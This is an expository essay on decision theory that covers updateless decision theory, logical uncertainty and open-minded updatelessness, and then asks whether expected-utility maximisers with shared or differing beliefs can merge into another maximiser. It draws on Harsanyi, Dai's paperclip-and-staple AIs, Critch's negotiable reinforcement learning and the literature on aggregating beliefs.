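An agent has what Demski and colleagues call "computational uncertainty" when it hasn't worked out something that follows from what it already knows, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. A logical inductor becomes good at estimating such things over time, but its first beliefs can be almost anything. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that a bridge design is sound, and a later calculation shows that the bridge would collapse. Its early beliefs might not connect the result of that calculation to whether the bridge stands, so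 by those beliefs the best policy may be to build the bridge whatever the calculation shows. UDT would follow that policy.

Demski and colleagues illustrate their preference with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin is now biased, and every possible bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. The stakes are still $10 on heads and $100 on tails.

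In version A, Omega considers only whether you would have paid *after the practice tosses you actually saw*. Let *p* be the probability of heads, given those tosses. A policy of paying is worth

−$10 × *p* + $100 × (1 − *p*) = $100 − $110 × *p*,

which is positive if *p* is below 10/11. When every bias is equally likely at the start, *n* heads in *n* practice tosses make the probability of another head (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight heads out of eight, *p* is 9/10 and you should pay. After nine out of nine it is exactly 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten out of ten it is 11/12, and you should refuse.

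In version B, Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen. If the coin lands tails, your chance of getting the $100 equals the total probability that you would have paid. If a sequence of practice tosses had a 1% chance of coming up, being willing to pay after it costs you at most 1% of $10, or 10 cents. It also adds one percentage point to your chance of getting $100 if the coin lands tails, which happens half the time, so you gain 50 cents on average. The gain outweighs the cost for every sequence, so you should always pay, whatever the practice tosses show.

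UDT gives both answers without modification. It acts on the evidence only when Omega does, so it departs from ordinary updating only when its prior gives it a reason to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own thinking the same way, acting on its improved beliefs unless it stands to gain by ignoring them. A terrible prior would then do much less damage.

Nobody has yet shown how to build such an agent. Practice tosses have a clear list of possible observations, but thinking can change all of an agent's beliefs at once, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete set of beliefs as the observation. However, at any given time a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of these statements, so the inductor would not yet have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat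 has proposed a way to extend the inductor's beliefs to such long statements, so that each change of mind counts as ordinary updating on an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few more conditions of this kind, a version of UDT 1.0 would tile.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, is more pessimistic. In the February 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that agents face a basic trade-off between learning from information and keeping the strategic advantages of ignoring it.

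Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π. If you don't know the digit, a policy of paying looks worth $45, as it did with the coin. If you work out the digit and let your choice depend on it, you will refuse when asked to pay, and you lose that $45. But knowing more mathematics helps with many other problems, many of which you can't foresee. For every fact, you face the same question of whether your later choices should depend on it.

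An agent has to decide which facts to use before learning them. If it learned them first, its decision would depend on those facts, and it would lose the advantage of not depending on them. It therefore has to decide using its prior, which may be a poor guide to which facts will matter. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, so they may already have made conflicting commitments when they meet.

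Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and replied that the trade-off concerns which *actions* should depend on the information, not whether the agent should have it. I think Soto's main point still holds, because the prior still determines which actions those are.

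A commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay in the coin version and refuse in the π version, and its early mathematical mistakes would do no lasting harm. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money if it often met games like the π version. If it expected such games, it would also have a reason to bind itself before doing the calculation, so it would not be fully stable.

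### Letting the prior change

Open-minded updatelessness is another compromise. The reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes it as letting an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. In the original July 2023 proposal, an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered or thinks further about how to choose a prior. Demski took up the idea a year later.

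*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a repeated mugging. Omega asks you for $100 and explains that you would have received $10,000 if a coin had landed the other way. You pay, but Omega returns every week forever with the same offer, based on *the same toss*. Under your prior, being willing to pay is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 each week, so UDT pays every time. Demski expects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

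A prior can prevent UDT from learning. Suppose your prior gives a 5% probability to your living in Lizard World, where lizards give $1,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Refusing on Earth is then worth $50, while paying is worth 95% of the usual $45, or $42.75. UDT therefore refuses, and keeps refusing however much evidence it gets that it is on Earth, because it never discards Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many odd possibilities like this one. The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

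Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, in which the agent follows UDT with a prior that gradually absorbs its past observations. For example, the agent might always use the beliefs it would have had ten weeks ago. If Omega keeps asking for payment over the same coin toss, this agent pays for about ten weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because its ten-week-old beliefs never include the latest result. It also stops worrying about the lizards once it has had good evidence for ten weeks that it is on Earth. Demski uses the condition mainly to show what ordinary UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that every rational agent must meet it.

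An agent that stops paying gives up stability. Before the endless mugging begins, it can foresee that it will stop after ten weeks, even though it believes at the start that each further week of paying would be worth $4,950. It would therefore pay for a device that forced it to continue. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who adds that UDT ignores evidence only when there is good reason to.

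Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose we want to give an AI our prior but can't tell which of two candidates is ours, and one of them would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which is right and use it, rather than compromise between them forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should use. An agent can also trust beliefs it doesn't yet have, much as Alice can think Bob is better informed than she is without knowing what he believes.

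Demski also suspected that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance. The 2025 theorems don't remove this worry, because they evaluate every policy by the agent's own prior. A UDT 1.1 agent that believes in Lizard World can satisfy Policy Fairness, see no reason to modify itself, and keep refusing Omega forever. If its prior also gave enough weight to worlds that reward self-modification for its own sake, Policy Fairness would fail and the agent might well modify itself.

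We might decide which parts of a prior to disregard by imagining its hypotheses bargaining with one another. They might agree to give up $100 in one possible world for $10,000 in another, but not every week forever, and they might refuse to give much to a hypothesis as demanding as Lizard World. Demski admits that this is only a sketch. In a single mugging, the world that pays gets nothing back, so it would have no reason to agree unless the deal were part of a larger bargain.

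## When two expected-utility maximisers merge, is the result one too?

Suppose two expected-utility maximisers, one with utility function U and the other with V, build a third agent and hand it everything they own. They have to settle what the new agent will do. Assume they share the same beliefs, since mergers between agents with different beliefs raise further problems. Each party judges a design for the new agent only by its own expected utility, so we can plot every design as a point on a graph, with expected U along the bottom and expected V up the side. The Pareto-optimal points form the upper right edge of the achievable region, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

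Two expected-utility maximisers can merge into another one if some merger is acceptable to both and the pairs of expected utilities they can achieve form a closed convex region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, every Pareto-optimal design maximises the expected value of *a*U + *b*V for some non-negative weights *a* and *b* that are not both zero. At least one of these designs is at least as good for each party as the merger they would both accept, so they would accept it too.

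### A line touching the frontier

To see why, pick any point P on the frontier. Every pair better for both parties lies above P and to its right, and none of those pairs is achievable. The achievable region and the region of improvements are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through P can separate them. The sum *a*U + *b*V is constant along this line, whose slope fixes the ratio of *a* to *b*. Every achievable point is on the line or below it, so none has a higher value of the sum than P.

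The convexity comes from randomising. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) assumes that the new agent can pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. Tossing a fair coin between two policies then gives each party the average of what the two would give. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) has an example of what goes wrong without randomising. Three options are worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2) to the two parties. None of them is better than another for both parties, so (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal, but no weights give it the highest score. With weights *a* and *b*, it scores 2*a* + 2*b*, while the other two score 5.5*a* + 5.5*b* on average, so at least one of them scores higher. Once the parties can toss a coin between the extremes, they can get (5.5, 5.5), which is better for both than (2, 2). In Demski's original, the two numbers are what an option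 is worth to one agent in two possible worlds, but the geometry is the same.

The ratio of the weights works as an exchange rate between U and V. Suppose the merged agent runs two factories. At the first, it could gain one unit of U by giving up one unit of V. At the second, it could give up one unit of U and gain three of V. If it does both, it has the same U as before and two more units of V, so its original plan was not Pareto-optimal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves a general version for agents that each control a separate part of the world. If their frontiers are smooth and they maximise differently weighted sums, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal.

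Where the frontier curves smoothly, only one line touches it at each point, so only one ratio of weights fits. At a corner, many lines touch it, so a range of ratios fits.

Maximising a weighted sum of U and V doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal design if one weight is zero, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. Critch and Russell state their result in both directions, as if it did. An agent that gives V no weight may choose a design that is worse for the second party than another that is equally good for the first. Requiring both weights to be positive fixes this but excludes some Pareto-optimal points. Che and colleagues prove that a point is Pareto-optimal exactly when a series of maximisations can select it, where each chooses among the options that tied for best in the previous one and the last uses only positive weights. With two parties, for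 instance, the agent might maximise U and then break ties in favour of V.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had reached the same formula from other premises in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out three premises: each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group's do too, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. These premises imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant.

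Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a fruit example to explain the proof. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Let *w* be the group's utility if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* its utility for the reverse. The task is to find *x*, the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry.

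1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, Ann and Bob get the apple and the strawberry on heads and two coconuts on tails. In the second, Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob the strawberry on tails. Each person has the same chances in both, so both are indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too.
2. The group maximises expected utility, so ½*x* + ½ × 0 equals half its utility for "apple, coconut" plus half its utility for "coconut, strawberry".
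3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise). If Bob gets a coconut either way, the group must agree with Ann, so "apple, coconut" is worth 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, "coconut, strawberry" is worth 0.8*v*.
4. Therefore *x* = 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

Step 2 assumes that the group itself maximises expected utility, but whether a merged group would do so is the question here. Harsanyi's theorem establishes what a merged maximiser would have to maximise to respect the parties' unanimous preferences, but not whether they would agree to build one. The geometric result doesn't assume that the merged agent is a maximiser. However, its weights fit only one point in one set of options, while Harsanyi's apply to every lottery the group might face.

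### Paperclips and staples

In September 2008, Dai gave a counterexample to merging by weighted average that involves two AIs with all-or-nothing goals. One gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function, but for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or by each converting half the universe.

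Suppose that in a war each would have a 30% chance of reaching its goal. A merged agent could achieve paperclips with probability 0.98 or staples with probability 0.96. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| Plan | Expected U (paperclips) | Expected V (staples) | U + V | 0.96U + 0.98V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.9408 |
| Make staples | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.9408 |
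| Toss a fair coin | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.9408 |

With equal weights, the merged agent always makes paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, and it refuses to merge because a war would give it a 30% chance of winning. Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples. But whatever the weights, the toss's score is the average of the scores for paperclips and staples, so it can never beat the better of the two. If the weights are in the ratio 0.96 to 0.98, all three options tie, so the merged agent may toss the coin but has no reason to prefer doing so.

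Dai concluded that the standard theory of rationality may be too narrow for agents that represent groups.

The example is consistent with the geometric result. The frontier is the straight line from (0.98, 0) to (0, 0.96). The coin toss gives a point on this line, which maximises 0.96U + 0.98V, as does every other point on the line. If the parties could rely on the merged agent to break ties by tossing a coin, an expected-utility maximiser would serve them both.

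This arrangement would be fragile, though. Suppose the merged agent lowers its estimate of the chance of achieving paperclips by one percentage point, to 0.97. Paperclips now score 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9312 and staples still score 0.9408, so it makes staples for certain and the paperclip AI gets nothing. Neither party would want to hand over its resources on those terms unless it was sure that the estimates would never change.

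### Tossing the coin first

The standard reply, which cousin_it suggests in a comment on Demski's post, is to toss the coin before building the new agent and let the result decide which utility function to install. In Dai's example, the two AIs toss a coin they both trust. On heads they build an agent that maximises U, and on tails one that maximises V. Before the toss their prospects are 0.49 and 0.48, which both prefer to war. The new agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that strictly prefers what it does. If the chance of achieving paperclips turns out to be 0.97, the paperclip AI's prospects fall only from 0.49 to 0.485.

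This restores closure under merging for parties with the same beliefs, but only if neither side can predict or influence the toss and the result binds both. If the coin lands heads, the staple AI has no chance of success under the deal, but war would still give it a 30% chance, so it will want to back out. The parties therefore have to give up control of their resources before the coin lands, perhaps to a machine that tosses the coin and builds the winner's agent.

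Whether closure has been restored then depends on what counts as the merged agent. The agent that exists after the toss is a maximiser. The machine that holds everything before the toss is not, if we treat it as an agent, because it requires a coin toss that no maximiser of a weighted sum would strictly prefer. This will look like a reason to reject the independence axiom to someone who counts the machine as the merged agent, but not to someone who regards it as equipment used to carry out the merger.

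Choosing between the parties' original goals can also be wasteful. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain materials that suit paperclips or materials that suit staples, and the AIs will find out which only after they merge. The merged AI succeeds with probability 0.98 if it makes the product that suits the materials, and with probability 0.5 if it makes the other. A pure paperclip maximiser therefore succeeds with probability ½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.74, so a coin toss between the two pure maximisers gives each party 0.37. An agent that maximises U + V would wait to see the materials and make whatever suited them, which gives each party 0.49. It strictly prefers this plan, so no coin is needed. The weights don't have to be exact, because the plan is at a corner of the frontier and stays optimal as long as neither weight is more than 1.96 times the other.

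The coin should therefore choose between weighted sums, and only where the frontier is flat.

### Curved and flat frontiers

A frontier curves when the parties have diminishing returns. Suppose each party values filling a share *s* of the universe with its product at √*s*. An even split gives each party √0.5, or about 0.71, while a coin toss for the whole universe gives each an expected utility of only 0.5. As the share varies, the pairs of utilities trace a quarter of a circle, and each point between the ends is optimal for a different ratio of weights. If the parties agree that the paperclip AI should get 0.8 and the staple AI 0.6, they can use weights in the ratio 4 to 3. The merged agent will then devote 64% of the universe to paperclips, because only that plan maximises its utility function. A small error in the weights changes the shares only slightly.

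Now suppose that each party values a share *s* of the universe at *s*. The frontier is then a straight line. A merged agent with equal weights is indifferent between all ways of dividing the universe, and one with even slightly unequal weights gives everything to one side. An even split is physically possible, unlike in Dai's example, but the merged agent would choose it only to break a tie. The parties can instead toss a coin to decide whether to build a maximiser of U or of V. Since their utilities are linear, each values an even chance of the whole universe as highly as half of it for certain.

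When the parties have finitely many basic options, the frontier consists of corners joined by flat edges. As the commenter jessicata noted under Demski's post, a coin toss between corners can reach any point on an edge. With infinitely many options, a flat stretch may also bend smoothly into a curved one. The point where the two stretches meet is not a corner, so any weighted sum of the parties' utilities that is maximised there is equally high along the whole flat stretch. cousin_it's solution is to maximise the weighted sum and break ties in favour of one party, which is a case of the repeated maximisation that Che and colleagues describe.

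So how often a merger needs a coin flip depends on what the parties want. Agents whose goals have diminishing returns can usually merge without one. This is harder for agents with all-or-nothing goals, like those in Dai's example, and for agents who value resources in strict proportion to their quantity.

### Describing a bargain and producing one

jessicata also raised a more general objection, and Demski largely agreed with it. The theorem shows that any Pareto-optimal outcome can be *rationalised* as maximising a weighted sum. It doesn't follow that maximising a weighted sum is how anyone arrived at it. jessicata's example is Nash bargaining, a rule that picks the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. The outcome always maximises some weighted sum, but the weights depend on which outcomes were available.

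In the diminishing-returns case, if the parties get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule splits the universe evenly, and weights of 1 to 1 give the same split. If a new technique then makes every share worth twice as much to the paperclip AI, Nash's rule still splits the universe evenly, but the weights that give this split are now 1 for the paperclip AI and 2 for the staple AI. An agent built with the old weights would give paperclips 80%, and the staple AI's utility would drop from 0.71 to 0.45. No single pair of weights reproduces Nash's rule in both situations.

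*A fungibility theorem*, a forum post, presents the geometric result as a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. A commenter asked why anyone would use the weights. The parties could work out the frontier, pick a point by Nash's rule, derive the weights from the slope there, and build a maximiser that recalculates the point they had already chosen. They could instead program the new agent to apply Nash's rule directly.

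Nisan, who wrote the post, replied that the parties should choose a single policy for every situation they might face. This is a good reply, though a limited one. Suppose the new technique has an even chance of working, and the parties merge before they know whether it does. If the merged agent applies Nash's rule again after they find out, the parties' expected utilities are about 1.06 and 0.71. If it instead uses fixed weights in the ratio 2 to 3, it gives paperclips about 31% of the universe if the technique fails and 64% if it works, and the expected utilities are about 1.08 and 0.72. Both parties do better with fixed weights because the agent directs more resources to paperclips when they are worth more.

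But the parties still have to find the ratio 2 to 3. Other ratios give other points on the frontier, some better for one party and some for the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Fixing the weights by formula, before looking at the outcomes, can produce a deal that one side would reject. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* tests the proposal to rescale each party's utilities to the same variance and then add them. In its example, two players get 0 each if both follow their own interests. The other outcomes are worth (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−4, 2). The two players' utilities already have equal variance, so the formula gives them equal weight and selects (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than with no deal. Weights of more than 3 to 1 in that player's favour would have left both at 0, but nobody would know to choose them without first looking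 at the outcomes. The paper therefore recommends that the parties first choose a point by some bargaining rule and then derive the weights from it.

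## What if the merging agents hold different beliefs?

Expected-utility maximisers with the same beliefs can merge into a single expected-utility maximiser, though they may need to toss a coin first. In the message with the paperclip and staple example, Dai also described two AIs that want the same kind of thing but can't merge this way because their beliefs differ.

The AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different priors. If they stay separate, each pays to try its own guess, because it expects a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2.

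Now suppose they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs. This agent gives each guess a 45% chance, so trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and it keeps both dollars. Each AI, by its own beliefs, would rather have its guess tried. Both can foresee what the merged agent would do, so both refuse to merge.

No other single set of beliefs would help, at least if the agent has to pay for its guesses in advance. A guess is worth its dollar only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right, and two different combinations can't both be that likely, so an agent with one set of beliefs will try at most one. The AI whose guess it ignores expects the pair to end up with one dollar and at most a 10% chance of the contents. Even if this AI received all of that, it would be worth no more than 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3, so the AI would rather stay separate.

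### Weights that shift

The merged agent can do better by keeping both sets of beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch worked out how a Pareto-optimal joint agent must behave when the parties disagree. Critch and Russell restated the result later that year, and Desai, Critch and Russell did so again in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

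Let E<sub>1</sub>[U] be the first party's expected utility by its own beliefs, and E<sub>2</sub>[V] the second party's by its own. As with shared beliefs, if the agent can randomise at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w<sub>1</sub> × E<sub>1</sub>[U] + w<sub>2</sub> × E<sub>2</sub>[V]

for some fixed weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>. Next, divide each expectation according to what the agent might observe. If the first party gives an observation o the probability P<sub>1</sub>(o), then the agent's response to o affects that party's total only through P<sub>1</sub>(o) × E<sub>1</sub>[U | o]. So when the agent sees o, it should pick the action *a* that maximises

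w<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>1</sub>(o) × E<sub>1</sub>[U | o, *a*] + w<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>(o) × E<sub>2</sub>[V | o, *a*].

The same formula applies at every later step, with o standing for everything the agent has observed so far. The probabilities are calculated given its past actions, and the expectations are calculated on the assumption that it will keep following the rule.

The agent therefore evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what happened. Suppose the weights start out equal and the agent observes something to which the parties had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.75 and 0.25. If the parties had given the next observation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, both products are 0.225 and the weights are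 equal again. Parties with the same beliefs always give an observation the same probability, so their weights never change.

This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update the probabilities of rival hypotheses, but here the agent also changes how much it serves each party's goals.

All three papers illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

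A robot with fixed weights can't follow the second policy, because once it sees the cake, the colour makes no difference to its calculation. With any weights between one third and two thirds, it halves the cake. A robot that starts with equal weights and lets them shift gives Alice a weight of 0.9 when the cake is red. It then gives her the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and halving it scores 20.

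Critch interprets this as settling a bet. Doing so lowers the total value, because two half cakes are worth 40 in total and a whole one only 30. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, giving Alice a whole red cake would score 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 for halving it, so the robot would halve it. The robot settles a bet only if the disagreement is large enough to make up for the lost value.

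The timing of the merger also matters. If Alice and Bob build the robot after seeing the cake, they agree on the cake's colour and have nothing to bet on. A robot that gives them equal weight will then halve the cake.

In the safe example, a merged agent that gives the AIs equal weight can pay for both guesses and give the contents to the AI whose guess works. Each AI values this plan at 2.7, so it scores ½ × 2.7 + ½ × 2.7 = 2.7, against 2 for returning the dollars. The AIs don't need a separate agreement about the contents, because nearly all the weight shifts to the AI whose guess works. If the first AI's combination opens the safe, for example, that AI had given this a 90% chance and the other at most 10%. Neither AI now has a reason to refuse the merger, but neither gains anything from the safe by merging. The merger therefore needs some other benefit, perhaps the savings on bargaining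 and enforcement that first led Dai to consider it.

### Disagreements that discussion would remove

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own beliefs in response. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. It is plausible for the AIs at the safe, because Dai attributes their disagreement to their priors. But people often disagree because they have seen different evidence, and then both may be making mistakes they could easily correct.

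*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example in which even agreement is misleading. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, and so concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A listener who knows the set-up can infer from these opinions that both drew white, so the number is even, whereas any average of the opinions would still favour "odd".

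Parties in this position should share their evidence before they merge, but they may not want to give it away. Critch suggests that one party might accept a smaller weight in exchange for what the other knows. A party might also misreport its beliefs to exaggerate how much the deal matters to it. Critch leaves both problems open.

### Why one set of beliefs can't serve both parties

Economists had reached a similar conclusion much earlier, while asking whether a group can have its own beliefs and values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions. They proved that the group's beliefs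 must then be those of one member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, obtained a related result without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. He used the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent behaves as if it had one set of probabilities and one utility function. To see the conflict, suppose Alice and Bob form a group that must satisfy these axioms and must also prefer whatever one of them prefers when the other is indifferent.

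1. Offer the group two bets, each with an apple for Alice as the prize. One pays out if the cake is red and the other if it is green. Alice prefers the bet on red, and Bob doesn't care whether Alice gets an apple, so the group must prefer the bet on red.
2. The group values Alice's apple equally whatever the colour of the cake. It can prefer the bet on red only if it thinks red is more likely.
3. Now make the prize an apple for Bob. By the same reasoning, the group must think green is more likely.

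The group can't think both, so no such group exists. A weaker requirement is that the group follow its members only when all of them strictly prefer the same option. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that for two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities, this leaves only dictatorship, in which the group copies one member's beliefs and utilities.

The algebra explains why. An ordinary maximiser values an outcome *c* in a state of the world *s* at p(*s*) × u(*c*), its probability for the state times its utility for the outcome. The joint agent values it at

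w<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>1</sub>(*s*) × u<sub>1</sub>(*c*) + w<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>2</sub>(*s*) × u<sub>2</sub>(*c*).

A sum of two products like these usually can't be rewritten as a single product. With equal weights, the cake robot values a whole cake for Alice nine times as highly as one for Bob if the cake is red, and one ninth as highly if it is green. An agent with one prior and one utility function would have the same ratio for both colours.

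So merging expected-utility maximisers with different beliefs and different goals does not always produce another expected-utility maximiser with a single prior and a single utility function over ordinary outcomes.

### Three ways to write the joint agent as a maximiser

Step 2 of the apple argument assumes that the group values Alice's apple equally whatever the colour of the cake. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if utility can depend on the state of the world in any way, because a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities then satisfies every requirement. The cake robot, for example, becomes a maximiser that assigns equal probability to both colours and gives Alice's share nine times as much weight if the cake is red as if it is green.

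But nothing in the robot's behaviour shows that it thinks the colours equally likely. It would make the same choices if it were 90% sure of red and cared correspondingly more about everything that happens if the cake is green. Any change in its probabilities can be offset by a change in its utilities. Mongin therefore considers this solution too easy, since "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

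Critch and Russell instead add a hidden variable, an imaginary coin weighted according to w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and tossed before the world began. If it landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility function counts, and if it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. An agent that never sees the coin, but maximises expected utility and updates on its observations in the ordinary way, will follow the Pareto-optimal policy. Its shifting weights are its changing beliefs about how the coin landed.

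Critch calls the variable a fiction and accepts that many people would consider it a mistake to mix facts and values like this. Still, many people feel that moral questions have answers they can discover by observing the world. Critch suggests that someone whose mind combined several outlooks in this way might have that feeling when the balance between them shifted.

A third approach, which suits UDT, drops probabilities altogether. The agent instead has a utility function over combined outcomes, each of which describes what happens in *every* possible world. For someone who thinks a coin is fair, this function might be the average of their utility in the world where it lands heads and the world where it lands tails. Alice's would be 0.9 times her utility in the red-cake world plus 0.1 times her utility in the green-cake world. A policy determines what the agent does in every world, so this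 amounts to a utility function over whole policies.

To merge, the parties add their functions with suitable weights. The result is another function of the same kind, so the class is closed under merging even when the parties have different beliefs. If the frontier is flat, they may still need a coin toss. With equal weights, the sum for Alice and Bob is highest if Alice gets the cake in the red world and Bob gets it in the green world. The merged agent can choose this policy at the start, so it never has to adjust the weights.

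This form is also more general because it can handle predictors. Critch's formula treats each observation separately, which is valid only if the agent's response to one observation has no effect in worlds where it observes something else. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition, since your response to heads determines what you receive on tails. Critch warns that the framework assumes a clear divide between the machine and its environment, which is inappropriate if others can copy or simulate the machine. A weighted sum over whole policies requires only that each party estimate, using its own prior, how good each policy would be. UDT 1.1 already uses such estimates to choose its whole policy at once. Two UDT 1.1 agents with different priors can therefore merge into a third agent that chooses in the same way, as long as nothing in their world reacts to how they randomise.

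The class is closed partly because it is so broad. For any policy, some utility function over combined outcomes ranks it first, so we learn very little about how an agent behaves from knowing that it belongs to the class. A narrower class contains only functions that add up a separate contribution from each world, which excludes, for instance, an agent that wants the same thing to happen in every world. This class is also closed, because adding two such functions gives another. But it still includes the cake robot, so even here we can't assume that an agent has definite beliefs separate from its goals.

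### Agreements founded on error

The plan for the safe is certain to leave the two AIs worse off as a pair. Paying for both guesses costs them two dollars, which they value at 4, and the contents are worth only 3 to them. Each AI accepts the plan because it expects the other to bear the loss, and at least one of them is wrong.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing (which is fatal) at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If they had similar beliefs, there would be no duel. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse a preference that both men hold only because they disagree about who will win.

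Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, and others because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international agency no reason to build the bridge, because they disagree about both what the bridge would do and whether their way of life should survive.

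As a remedy, Gilboa and colleagues propose respecting unanimous preferences between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. They prove that, under this condition, the group's beliefs and utilities must be weighted combinations of its members'. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, derives a similar rule from different axioms. His rule averages the members' beliefs, rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them. Groups formed in this way are ordinary expected-utility maximisers.

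But this is also the kind of agent that leaves the safe shut, which is why Dai's AIs refuse to build it. The economists are usually advising an observer who decides on behalf of other people and may overrule their mistakes. A voluntary merger, however, needs each party's consent, and each party judges by its own beliefs. An impartial observer may be right that the AIs would be better off in total with the averaged agent, but neither AI will agree to build that agent while still 90% sure of its own guess.

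The paper *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that what a group should believe is a question about evidence and what it should value is a question of ethics, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to answer both. But merging agents can't easily separate the two questions, because each party's consent depends on its beliefs and goals together.

Averaging beliefs also has a defect of its own, which is that the merged agent's beliefs can depend on whether the agents merge before or after they learn something new. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) gives a version of the duel with three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. The averages are 50%, 10% and 40%. Both men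 then learn that neither has a better weapon. If the group updates its averaged beliefs, it becomes 83% sure that the first man is stronger. If the men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, it is only 72% sure.

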